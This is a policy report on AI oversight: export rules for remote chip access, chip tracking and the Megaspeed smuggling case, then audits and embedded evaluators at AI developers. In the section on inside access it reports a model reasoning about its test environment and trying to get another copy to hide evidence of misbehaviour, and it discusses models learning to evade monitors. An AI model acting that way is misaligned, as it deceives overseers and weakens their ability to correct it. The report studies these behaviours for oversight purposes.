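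BIS now says that part of the practice was already illegal. An October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The *New Toaster* article in National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering only now that the rule covered renting all along. WilmerHale and Katten describe BIS as making a narrower claim, that the rule applies only where the restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. A data centre that rented 30 per cent of its capacity to a Chinese customer in 2025 would therefore seem not to have broken the rule. BIS encourages companies that did break it to report themselves.

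It is unclear whether BIS had the power to issue the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control the movement of goods, software and technology, but WilmerHale doubts that this covers services that a foreign company provides abroad using chips it already owns. BIS seems to have had doubts too, since it had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote use through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed that bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

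BIS can answer that the rule controls chips, not services. A supplier needs the licence for a shipment, and governments have long decided whether to allow shipments based on what the buyer will do with the goods. BIS's general regulations also define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so the idea that a chip can be "transferred" without moving isn't new.

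This argument is strong for new shipments. It is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips legally years ago and takes on a different customer, because only the recipient of the service has changed, and BIS used to say it didn't regulate that. A court could uphold the duties on suppliers and strike down those on existing data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt if Congress passed it.

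### What the government learns, and what stays in company files

Most of the new information stays with the companies. Katten says suppliers must be able to produce their records of customer checks, so BIS can ask for them but doesn't routinely receive them.

| Fact | What BIS receives | What companies must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted customers above 12 million aggregate TPP | Licence applications | Each customer's capacity across linked sites |
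| Chips sent to American-owned recipients in the five countries | Monthly reports | The recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Systems that only rank or suggest content | A filing with the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks made | That the system generates no new content |
| Owners of a data centre's other customers | Nothing unless it asks | Any ownership or control from a restricted country |
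| Customers' customers | Nothing unless it asks | Whether a customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company |
| Length, purpose and total FLOP of a job | No regular report | Only as much as the checks on restricted use require |

The monthly reports are the closest thing to a regular series of figures. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), they are due on the first business day of the following month. They list the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If an American cloud company installs 50,000 chips in Malaysia, BIS should know within weeks, but the report won't show who rents the chips afterwards or whether they train a model or serve one.

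BIS should learn more about use from the licence applications, but only where a restricted company is involved and the operator decides to apply. An operator that drops its Chinese customers instead doesn't need a licence, and BIS may never learn how much computing power those customers had been renting.

The rule is much less useful to a body like CAISI, which needs to know about the next frontier model wherever its developer comes from. An American developer could rent 100,000 chips in Texas for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and no one would have to report it under the rule, because the chips never leave the country and the customer isn't restricted. The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States, since the licence applies to exports and to transfers abroad. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company.

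To learn about the run in Texas, the government would need the duty that Heim and colleagues proposed for domestic customers, with a report due when the customer reserves the chips. They also warn that strict rules in one country could push developers to platforms in another. BIS can counter this while the world's data centres depend on American chips, by making customer checks a condition of supply, but it couldn't impose that condition on a platform that runs on Chinese chips.

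## The view that chips and data centres should be tracked directly

Developers and cloud platforms can only report what they know, and each has reasons to leave things out, so supporters of tracking hardware want officials to count chips directly. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. They cannot be copied or downloaded, and they are no use for training until they are installed in a building with a large power supply. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so an authority with the foundries' production figures would start from a nearly complete total.

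Officials could check later answers against that total. If TSMC has made a million chips of one type, each of them must be in a warehouse, in a data centre, scrapped or missing. A developer that understated its stock would leave a gap in the count. This check also works for chips that Google designs and keeps for itself, because a foundry still has to make them.

### From licence files to a register

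The US government's closest equivalent to a register is its export licence records, which list buyers and quantities. But a licence only permits a sale and doesn't show whether the chips were delivered. Lau and colleagues report that none of the nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by May, and that Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. An official who counted approvals as deliveries would have overestimated China's computing power by hundreds of thousands of chips.

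Smuggling causes the opposite error. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips wouldn't appear in any licence for a Chinese buyer. The estimate is uncertain because it has to allow for cases nobody has detected. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, said it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if 50 per cent is hidden, and ten times as much if 90 per cent is.

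A chip register would work much like a register of cars. The designer would enter each chip's serial number, model and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it. Officials could then add up computing power by owner, site or country. But a smuggler wouldn't report a sale to China, so someone has to check that the chips are where the register lists them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends combining a central register with remote location checks. The register would also need to cover chips already sold, and the designer may not know who owns them now.

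### Inspecting a sample

BIS already carries out end-use checks abroad, in which officers visit a buyer to see whether it still has the goods and uses them as promised. With a register, they could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and 500 are missing. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 63 per cent, so a small sample is good at detecting large-scale diversion but much less reliable for small thefts.

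Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real machines were moved on after inspections. Counting boxes would not have exposed such a scheme. Switching on the selected machines and checking the identity of their chips would have been a better test.

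### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification uses a similar test from a distance. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signals have covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to this maximum distance. Real replies take longer, because light travels at only about 200 km a millisecond in glass fibre, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. The chip is therefore probably much closer, but only the 1,500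 km limit is certain.

Even a rough location can show that a chip is outside mainland China. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shanghai and the rest of the Chinese mainland. The owner can slow a reply down, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. IAPS considers this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

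Location verification based on response times is less useful near a border. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To confine a chip to that distance, the server would need a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, so it would have to be very close to the chip. Officials could confirm that a chip was in Singapore far more easily than they could confirm which side of the border between Vietnam and China it was on.

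Another weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A small device in Singapore could then answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying each chip by distinctive features of its hardware instead, and their prototype did so with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. These results are promising, but the method would have to work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

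A chip's failure to reply is also hard to interpret. The chip may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security, so someone would have to check in person.

Feldgoise and his colleagues compared timed replies with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating chips, such as GPS. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all their requirements, which included accuracy and security. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This result depends on assumptions about how many chips smugglers divert and what the checks cost. Feldgoise acknowledges that timed replies have serious limitations, and wants inspectors to follow up the leads that timed replies produce.

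### What the Megaspeed records show

Different records of the same company's chips can vary widely, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Kondi found a network of owners who may have ties to China, and US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of the chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

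Even an accurate count of chips only shows where they were on the day of the count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", Tom's Hardware reported. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended the contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company, enough for about 68,000 chips at one kilowatt each. Any chips Megaspeed had there would have needed a new site or a new owner, and an earlier count couldn't show which of these happened.

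A chipmaker's sales records can also miss later deliveries by server makers and resellers. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list the next month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Yet *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found large imports after the date Nvidia says it cut the company off. Both accounts could be true, because Nvidia can stop its own sales while a server maker or reseller still has machines to deliver. BIS agents and Singaporean police also inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), but that inspection couldn't show what happened to chips that arrived later.

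Serial numbers have given the most specific evidence. Bloomberg learned from documents that two companies had submitted to Chinese regulators that a Shanghai data centre had Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. One company had offered a rack of 72 chips as security for a loan of about $14 million. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* describes how reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. Gigabyte then traced the equipment to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the servers got from there to Shanghai.

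A later newspaper investigation used the same method to identify nearly 400 servers at three companies in China, 28 of them with Blackwell chips. IBTimes UK's *400 Restricted NVIDIA Servers Found* reports that the three companies have connections to a former Megaspeed executive or her family. These connections do not prove that Megaspeed supplied the servers, and Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent chips directly to the Shanghai site. Huang told congressional investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. A register of resales would have helped settle the matter by showing the last declared owner of each server.

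On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They now need a licence to obtain US exports, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) says the department will probably refuse to grant one. According to Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, BIS, the department's export control bureau, cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not have to prove that any of the seven had diverted chips. Alibaba issued a denial after its Singapore unit was listed.

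The listing's reach is disputed. Gulf News reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that it left out the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain US technology. This could matter a great deal, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. BIS rejects his reading and says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. Either way, the listing restricts new supplies and doesn't locate the hardware Megaspeed already has. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted chips, but officials would need to check the results independently.

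### Nvidia's checks and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the free tool can verify the location and identity of chips and already monitors more than 100,000 of them, about as many as Amazon installs in 16 days. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, the company has not said when the software requirement will start.

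This requirement puts Nvidia in charge of checking its own customers. The data would help an authority only if Nvidia or the cloud company had to hand it over. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Nvidia says the tool can support audits by the US government, but those audits would be more convincing if officials could query the chips directly.

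The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the act in the annual defence bill. The final text had not yet appeared, and Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

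In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia had not confirmed his account when Newsroom America reported it in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it harder for the industry to argue that no kind of tracking is possible, although determined smugglers have not yet tested the software on a large scale.

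According to Newsroom America, the draft allows the Commerce Department to use inspections, timed replies or companies' statements about where their chips are. The choice matters because relying on company statements would mean trusting the same companies that tracking was meant to check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's version from March, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and refers to "periodic" audits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that owners can't rearrange their stock beforehand. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it by ordering surprise inspections.

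The March text covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so, like BIS's November rule, it would leave out clusters in the United States.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Countries that host data centres can count chips as they arrive. On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said some data-centre tenants had imported chips and then re-exported them. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating.

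Comparing the two figures could expose some of this trade. If a data centre imported 20,000 chips and its electricity use never rose by close to 20 megawatts, officials would have good reason to visit. But they would also need to know which chip models it had imported, since some draw more power than others. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers. Inspectors would need both to tell whether a chip on the site was the one that had arrived.

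The duty to declare GPUs will apply only to those under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to put the bill before parliament in 2027. The trade ministry didn't yet have details of the data centres' customers in China, and an analyst told the newspaper that operators who only rent out space may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Malaysia could therefore have good figures for chip imports without reliable information about who uses the chips.

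### What outsiders can see

An authority can learn some things without asking any company that owns or uses the chips. Satellite images show a large data centre under construction, often many months before it opens. Planning files can give the floor area, the number of backup generators and the size of the electrical connection. Grid operators know how much power a site has reserved and how much it draws. A building that needs as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, though the owner may put an unfamiliar subsidiary's name on the forms.

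Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines satellite images, permits and company announcements in a public database of large AI data centres. To estimate a site's power capacity, it sometimes counts and measures the fans on the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch has cautioned that the true cooling capacity can be as little as half its estimate or as much as twice it. A site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore hold between 50,000 and 200,000 chips at one kilowatt each. On the assumptions used for the 29-day training run, the same 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two months with the lower number of chips and two weeks with the higher. Permits and electricity data can narrow the range.

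Outsiders can sometimes detect chips directly. In October the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 374 Blackwell chips, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that appeared to be in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that the traffic could have passed through China while the machines were elsewhere. Operators can also secure the software as soon as they learn it is exposed, so this method can provide leads but not a regular count.

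Trade records are another source. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is far less than Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips that the documents name.

### Capacity without use

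All these methods measure how much computing a company or country could do. They don't show what the chips are being used for, or even whether they are training a model or running one for customers. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even perfect location reports wouldn't distinguish between the two. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible on a large scale. This argument is weaker, because an occasional timed reply is enough to catch a chip that has left the country.

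*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed's known business as renting chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and treats the suspected smuggling as a separate matter. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A register could list every rented chip at the correct address in Malaysia, under the correct owner, and officials would still learn nothing about the company in China that was using it.

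## The view that overseers need access inside the company

A developer could report its chips, training runs and cloud bills accurately and still leave officials unaware that its newest model tries to get around the company's controls. People who favour inside access want someone independent of the developer to test the model, read the logs of what it did and question the staff who dealt with it, because that is where evidence of such behaviour turns up.

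Tests alone may become less informative as models improve. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, observed in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaves less in tests, it may be safer, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR concluded that pre-release testing can't settle which, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Training records, for example, might show whether the developer had removed the bad behaviour or only taught the model to avoid the monitors that catch it.

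Outsiders can get this access in three ways. Testers who receive a model before release can study how it behaves, usually for a few weeks, but they know only what the developer tells them about its training. Auditors visit periodically and read policies, test records and incident files to check whether the company has kept to a standard. Evaluators placed inside the company work alongside its staff, so they can follow a model through training and see how the company uses it before customers do.

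### Testing before release

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, need the developer's consent. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

OpenAI described some of this access in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). It said it had worked with government institutes and with private testers, including METR and Apollo Research. Outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are copies saved partway through training, as well as the versions it was considering for launch. By comparing checkpoints with the final version, testers can see whether a dangerous ability appeared late and whether the last round of safety training changed anything.

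The developer still chooses what to lend. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI works through such agreements and concentrates on national security. Private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so a public tester has to recruit from a small pool and compete with employers who can pay far more.

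Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* adds that a laboratory test before release examines a model at only one point in time. It quotes CAISI's own view that monitoring after deployment is crucial. Testing before release also misses models that are never released, such as the research model involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the order of June 2026 provides

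President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route to early access and put security agencies in charge of it. According to National Law Review, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has only a consultative role.

Outsiders can't check these decisions because the cyber tests behind them are classified. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that agencies had 60 days to develop the tests. The government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", the companies that receive it early to strengthen their defences. This access may come well before the public launch.

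A draft in May had allowed 90 days. Trump called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against the draft. He said he didn't want a "blocker" that would endanger the American lead over China. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

### How voluntary it was by December

Six months later, American practice seemed to differ from that text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They made the remark in passing and did not list any approvals or refusals.

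The best evidence for their description comes from June, when, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. Officials thus stopped two models without needing the voluntary framework, so a developer invited to a voluntary review now knows that the government has other ways to keep its model off the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had already called the order's voluntary status a "fiction" when it came out, Lennett reports.

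The law itself had not changed. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer was still calling for mandatory reviews in November, which he would have had no reason to do if the law already required them. It is fair to say that, at the end of 2026, a developer in the United States may legally release a model without approval but takes a considerable risk if it does so against the administration's wishes.

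One forced suspension doesn't show that every developer waits for permission. This informal pressure also gets an oversight body little information, because no rule lists what a developer must hand over. Developers dislike the uncertainty too. CNA describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model but bar every other federal department from suspending one.

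### Audits and the deadline of 31 December

A safety auditor needs rules to check a company against, as an accountant does, but AI developers have mostly written their own, so a company could pass every audit by following weak rules. Policy Gradients, a think tank's newsletter, describes how the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, addressed this problem. A licensed private verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework would reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, and a separate auditor would certify that the company did follow it.

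In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which is nonbinding, six companies promised to accept outside auditors or evaluators. The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the companies and the heads of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

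CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to put minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

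A company that had not chosen an auditor by the meeting had four weeks to find one, and the auditor could start a month before the minimum standards exist. According to CNA, the White House statement doesn't specify which records the auditor may read or who receives the findings, so an auditor could learn how a developer divides its compute between customers and internal research without any official finding out. Nvidia's signature doesn't commit it to disclosing its chip orders, since its auditor will monitor the safety of models, not chip sales.

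Illinois has passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits once a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places its passage in the same few weeks as Trump's June order. The developer in the earlier examples, which needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, could complete a dozen such runs between audits. An annual audit can establish whether the company kept proper records of those runs and followed its own procedures, but it will usually come too late to affect any particular run.

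Two California bills deal with outside checks on AI. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, so officials would at least know who is auditing whom. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. Certification is optional, so a developer with something to hide could choose not to seek it.

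### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, as TheZvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Anthropic began with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, the company says it can't make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

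Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Not seeing the architecture may keep METR from learning the number of weights, in which case it would have to estimate a run's compute, in FLOP, from the logs of how long the chips ran.

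Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR has the highest level of access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

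OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. A year earlier, the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to its safety claims. The new assessors can also get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though each gets only what OpenAI agrees is needed for that assessor's work.

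| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; may publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such work |
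| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to covering what an oversight body would want to know about internal deployment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Testers who saw only the finished model could investigate the second question properly but would have little evidence on the other three.

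Most of these evaluators make long visits rather than holding permanent posts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week assessment as an initial exercise. TheZvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the arrangements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's promise. The same team might therefore count as the external auditor that the accord requires, even if it examines only one part of the company's work.

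### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

The companies choose their evaluators and set the terms of access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the research teams and decides which employees they may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Transluce sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

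Another of Apollo's terms, TheZvi reports, bars it from publishing what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account without other evidence.

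Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. The right is valuable because it lets the reviewer contradict a company that presents a heavily restricted review as a thorough one. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and an evaluator that hopes to work with the company again has a reason to soften its criticism.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to address doubts about evaluators' independence. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's rules provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods, and dispute resolution. These safeguards address the evaluator's interests better than the company's power to choose its evaluator. A rule against holding Anthropic's shares also would not cover every conflict. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging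 Face, whose prospective owner, Nvidia, develops its own models.

A government could select the evaluators itself. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes resident examiners modelled on those who oversee large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff inside its suppliers' factories to watch weapons being built. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

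The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which favours private verifiers, replies that the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the necessary tests because they don't exist yet. That is a good reason to support many groups that develop tests, but a weaker one for letting a developer choose which group examines it. The government could license several groups and assign them to companies itself.

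Whoever employs the evaluators will need many of them. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have decades of examined procedures. Six people who must also design their own tests will leave many incident reports and training records unread. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

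More staff wouldn't solve every problem. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Evaluators placed inside the company have some advantage over annual auditors because they can see a new system while its developers are still working out how to test it.

### Keeping secrets while letting people in

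Each outsider with access to a company's code or weights is another person a spy could recruit or whose account a hacker could steal. Companies also worry about leaking trade secrets to competitors. NDTV, drawing on Reuters, reports that this fear led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, which is why the two sides argued over redactions.

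The companies address this concern by keeping the work on their premises. METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI provides a secure environment on site. The government therefore doesn't have to build a second store of the same secrets, which was the danger Sastry and colleagues raised. A thief can still approach the evaluator, but can also approach the company's employees, and there are many more of them.

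The government may be unable to show national security secrets to private testers. Gottheimer told a November event that outside organisations can help developers assess models but lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. Testing whether a model could help to build a biological weapon may also require dangerous knowledge. These concerns support having government staff do the most sensitive tests, but they are a much weaker reason to stop private evaluators from reading training logs or asking how a company uses its model.

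### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would turn parts of these arrangements into law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had called in September for a legal requirement to place independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced in July.

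Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its annual audits. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

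The bills differ most on who does the testing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations. Under MONITOR, a developer would still need government approval before releasing a model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

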